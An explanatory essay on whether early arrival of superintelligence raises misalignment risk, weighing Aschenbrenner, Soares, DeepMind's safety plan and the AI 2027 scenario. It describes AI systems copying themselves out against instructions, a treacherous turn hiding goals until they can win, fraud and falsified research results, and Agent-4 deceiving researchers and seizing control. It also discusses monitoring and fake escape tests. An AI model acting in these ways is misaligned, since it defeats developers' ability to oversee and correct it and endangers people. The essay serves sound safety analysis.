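# Do Short AI Timelines Raise the Risk of Misalignment?

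## What the claim says and how to read it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Writers use different thresholds for AGI, so a forecast of when it will arrive means little without the definition it uses.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, rather than programming goals in directly, so the goals a system learns can differ from the ones they had in mind. Alignment research aims to prevent this. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could disempower humanity or even cause its extinction. It said it had no solution for steering or controlling such a system, because its methods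 relied on human supervision and people cannot reliably supervise something much smarter than they are.

People with "short timelines" expect AGI or superintelligence within a few years of when they are writing, so the dates they predict depend on when they made the prediction. OpenAI thought in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2026 that powerful AI, meaning AI better than humans at essentially everything, could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

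Many people with short timelines also believe that superintelligence would be more dangerous if it arrived early than if it arrived late. If R(t) is the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, given that superintelligence arrives at date t, the claim is that R(early) is greater than R(late), for instance that R(2030) is greater than R(2045). The usual reason is that people would have less time to do research, build institutions, notice warnings and correct mistakes. Someone who puts R(2030) at 4% and R(2045) at 2% accepts the claim just as much as someone who puts them at 90% and 60%. One can also accept it without any opinion on when superintelligence will arrive.

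### The longer argument around it

The claim is often one step in a longer argument that growth in computing power will lead to early superintelligence, and then to catastrophe. A well-known version is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, wrote that he relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

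The argument starts in the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, where Aschenbrenner adds up orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) of "effective compute", meaning the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and its GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and the models went, in his comparison, from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-schooler. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, a hundred-thousandfold increase. He also expected gains from letting models use tools and work on a problem for longer. He concluded that AGI, meaning a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or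 engineer, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

He also conceded that his error bars were large and that progress could stall as companies ran out of internet text to train on. Kannegieter (2024), writing in *Lawfare* two months later, objected that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Summary of Situational Awareness* notes that Aschenbrenner attaches no probabilities to his forecasts, which also makes it difficult to compute a risk from the essays.

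In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do AI research, a company could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers on its chips, and these might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Because the automated researchers would have to share limited computing power for their experiments, Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times more research effort yields only a tenfold speed-up. He also accepts that the last tenth of a researcher's job might resist automation and delay the explosion by a couple of years, but he still expects superintelligence by the end of the decade. Some of the early part of this account has since appeared in company reports. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2026), the company's AI agents now produce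 more than three days of research output for each day that its human researchers work. More output need not mean equally faster progress, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nonetheless called the acceleration dangerous and asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

The chapter *Superalignment* covers the final step, from superintelligence to catastrophe. Companies steer their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the behaviour they rate well. If a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, a human rater won't be able to tell whether the code contains a hidden security hole, so training can't penalise it. If progress were slow, researchers would meet such failures while the consequences were still minor and fix them one at a time. In an intelligence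 explosion lasting less than a year, the first notable failure might already be catastrophic.

Aschenbrenner writes "I am not a doomer" and considers the technical problem of alignment solvable. He expects developers to align somewhat-superhuman systems first and then use them to work on aligning their successors. His main fear is the speed of the intelligence explosion, and his argument about that would be much the same if AGI came in 2047. In his account, AGI in 2027 adds a separate danger because the field would be unprepared. In 2024 he counted perhaps a few dozen serious researchers on the problem, and he thought no company was on course to have the security, chain of command or measurements of alignment that the explosion would require.

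### Conditional risk and total risk

Two people who read a forecast that superintelligence is near may both conclude that the danger has gone up, but mean different things. One may mean that a catastrophe before 2035 is more likely, because superintelligence is more likely to exist by then. The other may mean that a superintelligence built soon would be more dangerous than one built later.

An invented example shows the difference between total and conditional risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of arrival by 2035 at 80% and the risk of catastrophe, given arrival, at 30%. The total risk from arrivals by 2035 is then 0.8 × 0.30, or 24%. If early arrival raises the conditional risk to 45%, the total becomes 0.8 × 0.45, or 36%, and the claim is about those extra 12 points. The total can also rise while the conditional risk stays at 30%. If the forecaster gave only a 40% chance of arrival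 by 2035 a year ago, the total has doubled from 12% to 24%, although an arrival in 2034 is exactly as dangerous as it was before. A rise in someone's total risk is therefore evidence for the claim only if the conditional risk has risen too.

The cut-off year can also mislead, because the remaining 20% of cases, in which superintelligence comes after 2035, carry risk too. If the conditional risk is 30% at every date and superintelligence is certain to come eventually, the total risk over all dates is 30%, however the probability is spread over the years. Earlier arrival then brings the danger forward without increasing it. If the conditional risk is instead 45% for arrivals by 2035 and 30% afterwards, the total is 42%, and it would fall if superintelligence became more likely to arrive after 2035.

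Readers can easily count the effect of short timelines twice. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 and gives a 45% chance of catastrophe has most likely assumed that today's companies will build it with something close to today's alignment methods, so the 45% already accounts for the shortage of time. Multiplying it by 1.5 "because timelines are short" gives 67.5%, which counts the shortage again.

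The error is harder to spot when the starting figure is an average. Suppose a forecaster's 30% risk estimate covers all arrival dates, with 80% of the weight on arrival by 2035, and suppose early arrival is one and a half times as dangerous as late arrival. The risk is then about 32% for early arrival and 21% for late arrival, since 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 21 is roughly 30. Raising the 30% to 45% for early arrival would be correct only if the 30% had described late arrival. Anyone adjusting a published figure for short timelines therefore needs to know which dates it covers.

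### Three meanings of "time"

"Less time" can mean fewer years until superintelligence arrives. It can also mean a faster transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, known as takeoff. Or it can mean that researchers have less time to study advanced systems similar enough to dangerous AI for the findings to carry over.

A later arrival of superintelligence does not necessarily mean more time with human-level AI beforehand. In one scenario, human-level AI appears in 2027 and superintelligence in 2031. In another, human-level AI appears in 2044 and superintelligence six months later. The second scenario gives the world more than a decade of extra preparation, but only six months with human-level systems instead of four years. Someone who thinks alignment research progresses mostly through experiments on such systems might well prefer the first scenario.

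OpenAI took a position of this kind in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which sorts possible futures by whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast. Many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations. They expected that if AGI came soon, coordination would be easier and takeoff would be slower, because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that lets AI improve suddenly once somebody finds a new method. OpenAI has since moved further from the idea of a sudden leap and now sees AGI development as a process of continuous improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. But continuous progress can still be fast enough to leave researchers as little time as a sudden jump would.

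A slow takeoff does not guarantee useful time with advanced systems either. Aschenbrenner expects the first human-level systems to reason in written English, which people can read, and later designs to reason in internal states that nobody can read. Years of experience with the readable systems might then help little with the later ones.

AI progress can also be too fast for institutions to keep up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a fast takeoff would leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Progress may already be too fast in the years before takeoff. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he doubts that political institutions can act nearly that fast.

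### Cause or correlation

Suppose AI that arrives early would turn out worse on average. On a causal reading, the lack of time makes it less safe, so the same developers, under the same pressures, would have built something safer if they had finished ten years later. On a correlational reading, some other factor makes AI both arrive early and turn out dangerous, and the early date does not itself cause the danger.

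The causal reading is that "safety progress takes time," a phrase from *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity. The essay calls for enough time at each stage of AI development to ensure that the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. This requirement is narrower than a late arrival date, because ten idle years before the decisive stages begin would not meet it.

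Rivalry between states is the obvious candidate for a common cause of short timelines and carelessness about safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a close race between the United States and China would drive both through the intelligence explosion at full speed, each too afraid of the other to stop for safety. Such a race would plausibly also make advanced AI arrive sooner, since it would attract money and put whichever side delayed at a disadvantage. Short timelines and carelessness would then be correlated even if extra years did not themselves reduce the risk of misalignment.

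The two readings differ over what a delay would achieve. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 in a world with a frantic race, where the risk is 50%, and in 2045 in a calm world, where the risk is 20%. A chip shortage then delays arrival in the racing world until 2035, but the race stays just as frantic. The risk stays at 50% if the race alone explains the difference in risk between the two worlds, but falls if lack of time also contributes. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who has just learned that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 and only wants to know how worried to be.

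The two readings can both be partly true, and Aschenbrenner's account combines them. In his account, extra time makes development safer, and the rivalry determines how much extra time there is. He says a country can "cash in" a lead over its rivals, for example by halting for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get better assurance of safety. A country could do that with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one.

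### What the published estimates measure

Most sources estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, or of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Few estimate the probability of misalignment itself.

Misalignment need not lead to either. Aschenbrenner's examples of alignment failure include an agent that commits fraud and an automated researcher that falsifies a result, and society would survive both. An existential catastrophe could also happen without misalignment. According to Semafor, Amodei warns of autocratic states that use AI for repression and individuals who use it to make bioweapons, as well as AI that seizes power for itself. Aschenbrenner thinks that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the largest risk from AI.

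The date of arrival may affect these dangers differently. If superintelligence arrived during a period of high international tension, the chance of a war with new weapons might rise while the chance of misalignment did not change. Forecasters of existential catastrophe would rightly report a higher risk, but their answers would seem to support a claim about misalignment that they had not addressed. Takeover estimates are a closer measure of misalignment, since a system that seizes control against its developers' wishes is misaligned by definition, but they leave out misaligned systems that lack the ability or opportunity to take over.

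### The opposing view and the available evidence

Opponents of the claim deny that R(t) falls as t gets later, or at least that it falls by much. Some hold that aligning a superintelligent system is equally hard whatever year it arrives. Others think nearly all the useful work happens in the last few years before arrival, whenever that is, so extra decades beforehand make little difference. Still others expect an earlier superintelligence to be easier to align, because it would resemble models that researchers already understand or because less spare computing power would have accumulated. Someone who rejects the claim can still think superintelligence is dangerous, for example by putting the risk at 80% for every date.

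All the evidence is indirect, because nobody has seen a superintelligence arrive. Conceptual arguments identify ways in which more time could help or fail to help, but don't settle how much. Formal models estimate the size of those effects, and their results depend on their assumptions. A few forecasts and surveys give risk by arrival date, which is the closest we have to comparing early and late arrival directly, but they record opinions. Experiments can test whether AI systems are able to do alignment research and so make up for having fewer years. Trends in safety research and regulation show whether people have used the time so far, and the incidents and training pauses of 2026 show how companies and governments responded to warnings.

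## Why less time could mean more risk

Fewer years before superintelligence could raise the risk of misalignment in four ways. Researchers might not finish work that takes a fixed number of years. Governments might not have laws, auditors and treaties in place. Early failures might come too late for anyone to learn from them. Developers would have fewer chances to build a system, find its faults and repair them before they build one they can't repair.

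### Research that more people cannot speed up

The best-known argument about research comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) answered people who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more. He thought this was usually a bad trade because some alignment research is serial, meaning that its steps must be done in order, so adding people can't shorten it much.

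He illustrated the point with invented numbers. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that separate teams can work on in parallel, so 180 good researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. The whole job takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, and alignment fails even if the same project completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

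In this example the risk drops suddenly at year 25. Nobody knows how long the serial part will really take, and that uncertainty makes the estimated risk fall gradually instead. Suppose the serial part is equally likely to take any time from 5 to 45 years. The chance that researchers haven't finished is then 87.5% if AGI arrives in 10 years and 50% if it arrives in 25, falling by 2.5 percentage points with each year in between. Unfinished research might not lead to catastrophe, but if it makes catastrophe more likely, R(t) falls as t increases.

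Soares expects the serial part to be mostly theoretical. He thinks observing how AI systems behave is easy to divide, because large teams can pool their findings, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is harder to split up. He compares it to Einstein's development of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required somebody to withdraw for years and rebuild the ideas. He also argues that technical fields tend to form around slightly wrong concepts, and that only a new generation, trained in the field but not attached to it, manages to replace them. If alignment needed three such turnovers, five years would be too few at any level of funding.

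Soares anticipated the reply that money and talent will arrive once AGI is close, and that researchers will then have a real misaligned system to study. On this view, they could fit a great many person-years of work into a few calendar years. Soares answered that this helps only if little of the work must be done in sequence, and he expected researchers to have a handful of years at best after the first rudimentary AGI.

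Commenters on the essay questioned the premise. One pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineers can divide their work among many people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. This is the most damaging reply, because if alignment is mainly engineering, a large enough effort could make up for most of the missing years. A defender of Soares answered that alignment wasn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knew how to do it even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers would become useful only after someone had found a framework for them to work in. Both sides argued by analogy with other fields, and which analogy fits depends on what kind of problem alignment turns out to be.

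Another commenter doubted that anyone needs a complete theory. A rough "craft" of alignment might be good enough for systems near human level, and developers could then use those systems to improve the craft before building stronger ones. This requires a slow enough takeoff and AI systems that can do useful alignment research. A further comment criticized the practical advice on the grounds that people often can't tell in advance which work is serial, since research that later proves to be the bottleneck may look easy to divide at first.

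Soares did not estimate how much a year of delay is worth outside his toy example. A commenter pressed him to, then suggested that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic route to AGI and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth around 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. By this estimate, stretching that period from two years to sixteen, which is three doublings, would gain 1.5 to 3%. The commenter gave no derivation, and the figure covers everything that might go better with more time, not only alignment. The estimated effect is also much smaller than in Soares's example, where two years determine the whole outcome.

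The estimate measures an interval, and the other commenters disagreed about when that interval starts. One expected it to be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of, much as a blind evolutionary search might produce a working mind that nobody could explain. Another thought it had already begun, since AGI might well be a very large version of the language models that existed in 2022. If the interval has already begun, each year superintelligence is delayed adds a year to it, and the estimate supports the claim directly, though weakly.

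### Research chosen because it will be ready

A deadline also affects which research people start. A five-year doctorate that begins in 2026 ends after 2030, so a student who expects superintelligence by then has a reason to choose something quicker.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind is planning for AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they want their approach to be "anytime", meaning that the company could put the safety measures in place quickly if it suddenly had to. They therefore favour measures that fit into the way companies already train models.

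Their plan has two lines of defence. The company first tries to train a model that doesn't pursue misaligned goals, using AI systems to help people judge outputs they couldn't judge alone. In case that fails, the company also monitors the model and restricts what it can access, as a security team would with an employee it didn't trust.

The authors acknowledge that some other approaches might provide stronger theoretical guarantees than their quicker, more empirical methods, which have "rough edges", but it is unclear whether those approaches will be ready in time. They also leave the new risks from superintelligence for future work and plan only for capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale. These choices make sense for someone who may have only five years. But if superintelligence arrives in five years and the rough methods fail on it, the stronger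 ones will not be ready.

Quick work aimed at short timelines isn't wasted if AI arrives later. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* notes that such work builds a research community that can move on to other problems. The same essay also warns that putting off all long-timeline work would do harm, because some of it helps only if researchers start now. A belief in short timelines can therefore do some damage even when it is false. Suppose superintelligence comes in 2045 and a crucial research programme takes 18 years. If researchers begin it in 2026, they finish in 2044. If they spend 2026 to 2030 on stopgaps and begin the programme in 2031, they finish in 2049, four years too late. In that case the forecast would have made a late arrival riskier, and the difference in risk between early and late arrival would be smaller than it looks.

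### Institutions with fixed lead times

Institutions could lower the risk of misalignment by making developers take precautions that competition discourages. Shah and colleagues describe technical solutions as only half of the picture and want common standards to keep companies from lowering safety to compete with each other. A law can require a developer to test a model for hidden goals, an auditor can check that the developer tested it properly, and a treaty can let one country stop development without falling behind another.

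Safeguards take time to set up, and the steps mostly have to happen in order. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass an AI safety law, the government needs another year to open an agency and hire its staff, and the agency needs two more to write standards and train auditors. If the process starts in 2026, the first proper inspections take place in 2031. That would be too late for superintelligence that arrives in 2030, but if it arrives in 2040, inspectors will have had nine years to learn which of their rules don't work.

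Faster AI progress does little to shorten this schedule. AI could help officials draft a bill in an afternoon, but members of parliament would still have to negotiate it and companies would need time to comply. Auditors also need experience with real audits, which they can only get as developers produce systems to inspect.

Treaties may need the most lead time, because rivals must first work out how to check on each other. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave an example from arms control in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin. Negotiators had the idea of sawing weapons in half with a circular saw, out in the open, so that the other side's spy planes could see they had been destroyed. Ord said that people find solutions like this only after working on a problem for a long time. AI models are much easier to hide than bombers, and a treaty would need equally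 inventive ways to show that a rival isn't training a forbidden one.

Governments might not use the extra years, though the argument assumes they would. Politicians often act only when a danger is close, so if advanced AI arrived later, they might just start preparing later. Governments can also move very fast in a crisis. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's identification, although new vaccines had usually taken many years.

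The vaccine case also shows the limits of moving quickly in a crisis. Regulators could act fast because they already had drug agencies, trained reviewers and an established method for running clinical trials, and scientists had been working on the underlying technology for decades. A government that faces misaligned AI without a comparable agency or an agreed test would have to create them during the emergency. It can save time by passing laws in advance that take effect once a model crosses some threshold of ability, but somebody still has to be able to measure whether a model has crossed it. Extra years therefore help very little unless governments begin building this capacity well before they feel any urgency.

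### Warnings early enough to use

A warning shot is a visible, survivable AI failure that leads people to take the danger more seriously. For example, an AI system might copy itself to outside servers against its developer's instructions, and the developer might catch it before it does much harm.

Such a failure lowers the risk only if someone notices it and works out that the system was pursuing a goal of its own and had not simply malfunctioned. Other developers then have to believe this, researchers have to find a remedy that treats the cause, and companies have to apply it to the next systems they build. If the investigation takes six months, the research a year and adoption another eighteen months, the warning has to come at least three years before superintelligence. A warning only one year before would leave researchers halfway through their search for a remedy.

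The gap that matters here is the time between the first AI capable of a revealing failure and the first AI capable of a catastrophic one. A later arrival of superintelligence doesn't widen this gap by itself, though both may depend on the general pace of progress. If AI advanced at half the speed throughout, superintelligence would arrive in ten years instead of five, and a warning would come four years before it instead of two. If only the early years were slower, the gap would still be two years.

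Small failures may be useful even when nobody draws a broad lesson from them. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that if weak models spread, people can develop defences that grow stronger as the models do, much like an immune system. Defence is much harder if the first model to spread is already extremely powerful. He fears that many proposed safety measures make this worse by preventing every small failure until a measure breaks and a large failure comes at once. Ajeya Cotra, his discussion partner, suspects that he is assuming defenders will be able to keep up with attackers. Narayanan's example concerns the spread of dangerous models, and it applies to misalignment only if weak misaligned systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of strong ones.

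More time might not produce a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable failure that people could learn from. A weak AI system with bad goals may reveal them through clumsy attempts to get its way, but a more capable one could recognise that it would lose and cooperate until it could win. Researchers call the moment when it stops cooperating a treacherous turn. If AI systems learn to hide their goals before they are capable of causing such a failure, there may be no warning shot, and waiting longer would only bring more years of reassuring behaviour.

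People can also ignore a clear warning. They might patch the particular fault and carry on, or decide that the incident shows how badly they need to beat their rivals. Alarms about harms that never appear can make officials less willing to listen the next time. More time helps somewhat because it allows for more than one warning. If each warning independently has a 30% chance of producing a serious response, four warnings give a 76% chance of at least one. The real gain is probably smaller because the responses are unlikely to be independent. Whatever led a government to dismiss the first incident, such as fear of losing a race, would still be there at the second.

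### Rounds of building, testing and repair

Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt. They build it, see how it fails, repair it and build again. If one round takes a year, a developer who starts in 2026 can complete four rounds if advanced AI arrives in 2030 and nineteen if it arrives in 2045. Suppose each round removes a fifth of the remaining flaws. Then about 41% of the original flaws remain after four rounds, and about 1.4% after nineteen.

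This simple count leaves out the new flaws that more capable models bring. A developer who spent fifteen years perfecting a chatbot might learn little about an AI system that plans for months and runs a laboratory. Only rounds with systems fairly close to the dangerous ones reduce the risk, and a later arrival date doesn't guarantee more of them. If six generations of models separate today's AI from superintelligence, developers get six rounds whether it arrives in 2030 or 2045. But with the later date each round lasts longer, so testers can look for failures that take time to show up, and researchers can understand a flaw instead of training the model until the symptom disappears.

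Shah and colleagues rely on iteration of this kind. They assume that AI capabilities won't jump far ahead without a matching increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort, so developers can test their methods on each generation and find mistaken assumptions as capabilities grow. They make no assumption about how many months this takes. They accept that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that people have very little calendar time to notice and respond to problems, and in that case they expect to hand more of the safety work to AI. Their method can therefore work when progress is fast, as long as the steps between models stay small and testing keeps up. They think developers would very likely miss some major problem if a single step led from chatbots to a system that could replace all human workers.

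Even if developers improve AI in small steps, they eventually build a system capable of taking control from them. Before then, developers who find a misaligned system can switch it off, work out what went wrong and train another. After that, a misaligned system can stop them from doing so, which means they can't use what they would learn from their most informative failure.

Good behaviour in the earlier rounds can't rule this failure out, because a misaligned system that is waiting for an opportunity behaves as well during testing as an aligned one. In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Shah writes that the "natural" way to tell the two apart would be to let the AI gain enough power to take over easily and see whether it does. He adds that this was never an option, so researchers have to use other tests as proxies. For example, they might give a model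 a fake opportunity to escape and hope the model mistakes it for a real one.

Extra rounds can help even with the last one, because each round lets researchers compare their predictions about the next model with how it behaved. A method that has predicted the behaviour of ten generations deserves more trust than one that has predicted two. Monitoring and restricted access can also delay the point of no return, because a system that could escape from a careless developer might not escape from a careful one. But Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as AI pulls further ahead of its supervisors, so these measures probably only postpone the last round.

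### A decision made in months

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario that former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, combines all four problems in a single decision. In the scenario, an American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, and by autumn 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, is better at this research than any human. OpenBrain's safety researchers then find worrying but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and has goals of its own. A Chinese competitor is only about two months behind, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

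The scenario has two endings. In the first, the committee carries on after some quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, the company and the government come to depend on it, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the second, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside alignment researchers and confirms that the model is misaligned. OpenBrain shuts it down, returns to an older system and builds new ones that reason in English that people can read. These remain under human control and become superintelligent in 2028, though a small group of people gains enormous power.

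The committee gets its warning in time but has only weeks to interpret it, with no established procedure and no independent inspectors whom everyone already trusts. OpenBrain can repair its mistake only because Agent-4 can't yet stop the repair, so the same warning might have been useless a few months later.

In both endings of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives within months of the same date, so the date can't explain why only one ends in extinction. The outcome depends on whether people stop and start again during a short period when their system is advanced but still controllable. An extra decade beforehand might well have helped, by giving the committee better tests for deception and a larger pool of researchers. AI 2027 doesn't include that version, and a scenario can only show that a chain of events is coherent, not how likely it is. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo welcomed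 evidence that AI tools were speeding up programmers less than the programmers believed, because it meant more time before AI could automate AI research.

### What depends on the date and what depends on takeoff

Changing the arrival date affects the four mechanisms differently. We can compare the earlier example, where human-level AI appears in 2027 and superintelligence in 2031, with the case where human-level AI appears in 2044 and superintelligence follows six months later.

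Serial theoretical research benefits from the later date. Counting from 2026, theorists would have about five years in the first case and eighteen in the second, and takeoff speed makes little difference to work that can be done without an advanced system. Institutions also benefit mainly from having more years in total, since governments can pass laws and train inspectors long before human-level AI exists. But takeoff speed affects how well institutions perform at the end. An agency with fifteen years of experience may still be too slow if it has only six months to recognise a new danger, and much of what it learned from weaker systems may no longer apply.

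Opportunities for warning shots and iteration depend much more on the speed of takeoff than on when human-level AI arrives. Four years with human-level systems would allow time for a failure, an investigation and several new generations of models, while six months may not be enough for one full round, whatever the year. The years before human-level AI arrives help only to the extent that weaker systems fail in ways similar to human-level ones.

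*Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a new kind of AI, quite different from today's language models, will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. On the first view, a team of thirty could do the work in a year or less, and nobody would deploy the new kind of AI, even inside the company, before it was able to take over. If that is right, developers will get no useful warnings from the dangerous kind of system and no chance to fix problems over successive versions, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060. A later arrival could then lower the risk only by allowing more time to improve theory and institutions.

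Early arrival could also come with a slower takeoff, as OpenAI expected in 2023. Theorists and legislators would then be worse off if superintelligence arrived in 2031 rather than 2044, but the people who test and repair AI systems would have several more years with the models they most need to study.

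## Why the calendar might not matter, or early arrival might be safer

Opponents of the claim think either that the date makes little difference to the risk or that early arrival would be safer. Some of their arguments contradict each other. For instance, superintelligence can't be both equally hard to align at every date and easiest to align now.

### A problem that is equally hard in any year

A training method that gives an AI system the wrong goals in 2030 would give the same system the wrong goals in 2045. In this respect, alignment difficulty, meaning the amount and kind of work needed to make a superintelligent system reliably aligned, seems to be a property of the problem that doesn't change with the date. If so, it looks odd to say that the same superintelligence would be more dangerous because it arrived early.

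Some optimists think timelines matter little because alignment is fairly easy. Companies already have commercial reasons to make AI do what its users want, since nobody will pay for a coding assistant that sabotages their code. They test each model, correct the faults they find and keep the methods that work. If this ordinary care is sufficient, developers will have done enough by 2030, and the risk will be low whether advanced AI arrives then or in 2045.

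Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think alignment research is so far behind that a few more years would not be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They compare the present understanding of AI to alchemy and want governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. On this view, the risk is close to 100% whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2035.

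Even if the difficulty of alignment is fixed, the risk can depend on the arrival date, because more time can make people more likely to finish the work. Suppose catastrophe follows if and only if the alignment work is unfinished. Arrival in 2030 is then riskier than arrival in 2045 by the probability that the job takes more work than people will have done by 2030 but no more than they will have done by 2045. Someone who is sure that ordinary care is enough, or that the problem will take a century, puts that probability at zero. So does someone who gives each of those a 50% chance, which makes the risk 50% at either date. Each percentage point this person shifts to the possibility that the work is finished between those dates adds a percentage point to the difference in risk. Nobody has ruled out that possibility, so fixed difficulty is a reason to expect a smaller difference between early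 and late arrival, but not to expect none.

The optimistic view also depends on developers taking ordinary care. If AI arrives early because they are racing, they may not, and alignment could fail even if the problem is easy.

On the pessimistic side, Soares himself thinks more time would help if people used it well. In early 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares replied that if AI stopped becoming more capable, researchers would have "many years' worth" of alignment work to catch up on, such as learning to understand what happens inside existing models. He added that "we die" if capabilities keep running ahead of alignment at the current ratio, or even a slightly better one. The version OpenAI published includes a sentence, absent from the draft he quotes, that calls for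 the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase.

If the ratio is what matters, a later arrival lowers the risk only when progress in capabilities slows relative to progress in alignment. If all AI research, including alignment, took three times as long, superintelligence would arrive much later, but Soares would have no reason to feel safer. He would have a reason if only capabilities research took three times as long, even though superintelligence might arrive on the same date as in the first case.

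### Only the last years before arrival

In 2013, researchers preparing for advanced AI had little reason to expect that the leading systems ten years later would be language models. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, later recalled that AGI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch to win games. Researchers who prepared for such agents would have worked on teaching human values to a system that knew nothing about people. If the next fifteen years bring another surprise of this size, much of today's alignment research could suit the wrong kind of system. It would then matter little whether superintelligence came in five years from language models or in fifteen from something else, because researchers would get a few useful years in either case.

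*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) is the fullest defence of this view. Hadshar and Lintz tried to reconstruct OpenAI's reasons for preferring short timelines with a slow takeoff, though neither worked there or fully accepted the case. They argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems. Governments also tend to regulate a technology after they have seen it, and the public learns to live with AI by using it. So it can make sense to give up some time before takeoff in exchange for a longer takeoff.

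Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, roughly estimated this trade-off in an online comment in 2023. He thought that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the whole timeline forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and training new researchers also take time. Progress would then be slower later. Losing a year now and gaining half a year later breaks even if later years are twice as valuable. He also thought that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to the danger.

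He applied the same reasoning to the past. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but it would have advanced more slowly from there, because developers would already have found the easy improvements and been paying for very large training runs. Safety researchers would have had more years with models worth studying.

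Christiano thought faster progress had stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3 and was probably harmful by 2023, though less harmful than it seemed to people who ignored the time gained later. He acknowledged that he might eventually decide good safety work had not properly started by 2023, in which case speeding up even then would have helped. A researcher from AI Impacts, which studies the history of technological progress, questioned whether any time is gained later. In the group's preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not lead to slower progress afterwards.

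Even if early years of research are worth much less than late ones, they add up. Suppose the last two years before superintelligence count fully and each earlier year counts for a tenth. Arrival in five years gives researchers the equivalent of 2.3 late years, and arrival in twenty gives them 3.8, about two-thirds more. The risk would be the same regardless of arrival date only if the early years were worth almost nothing.

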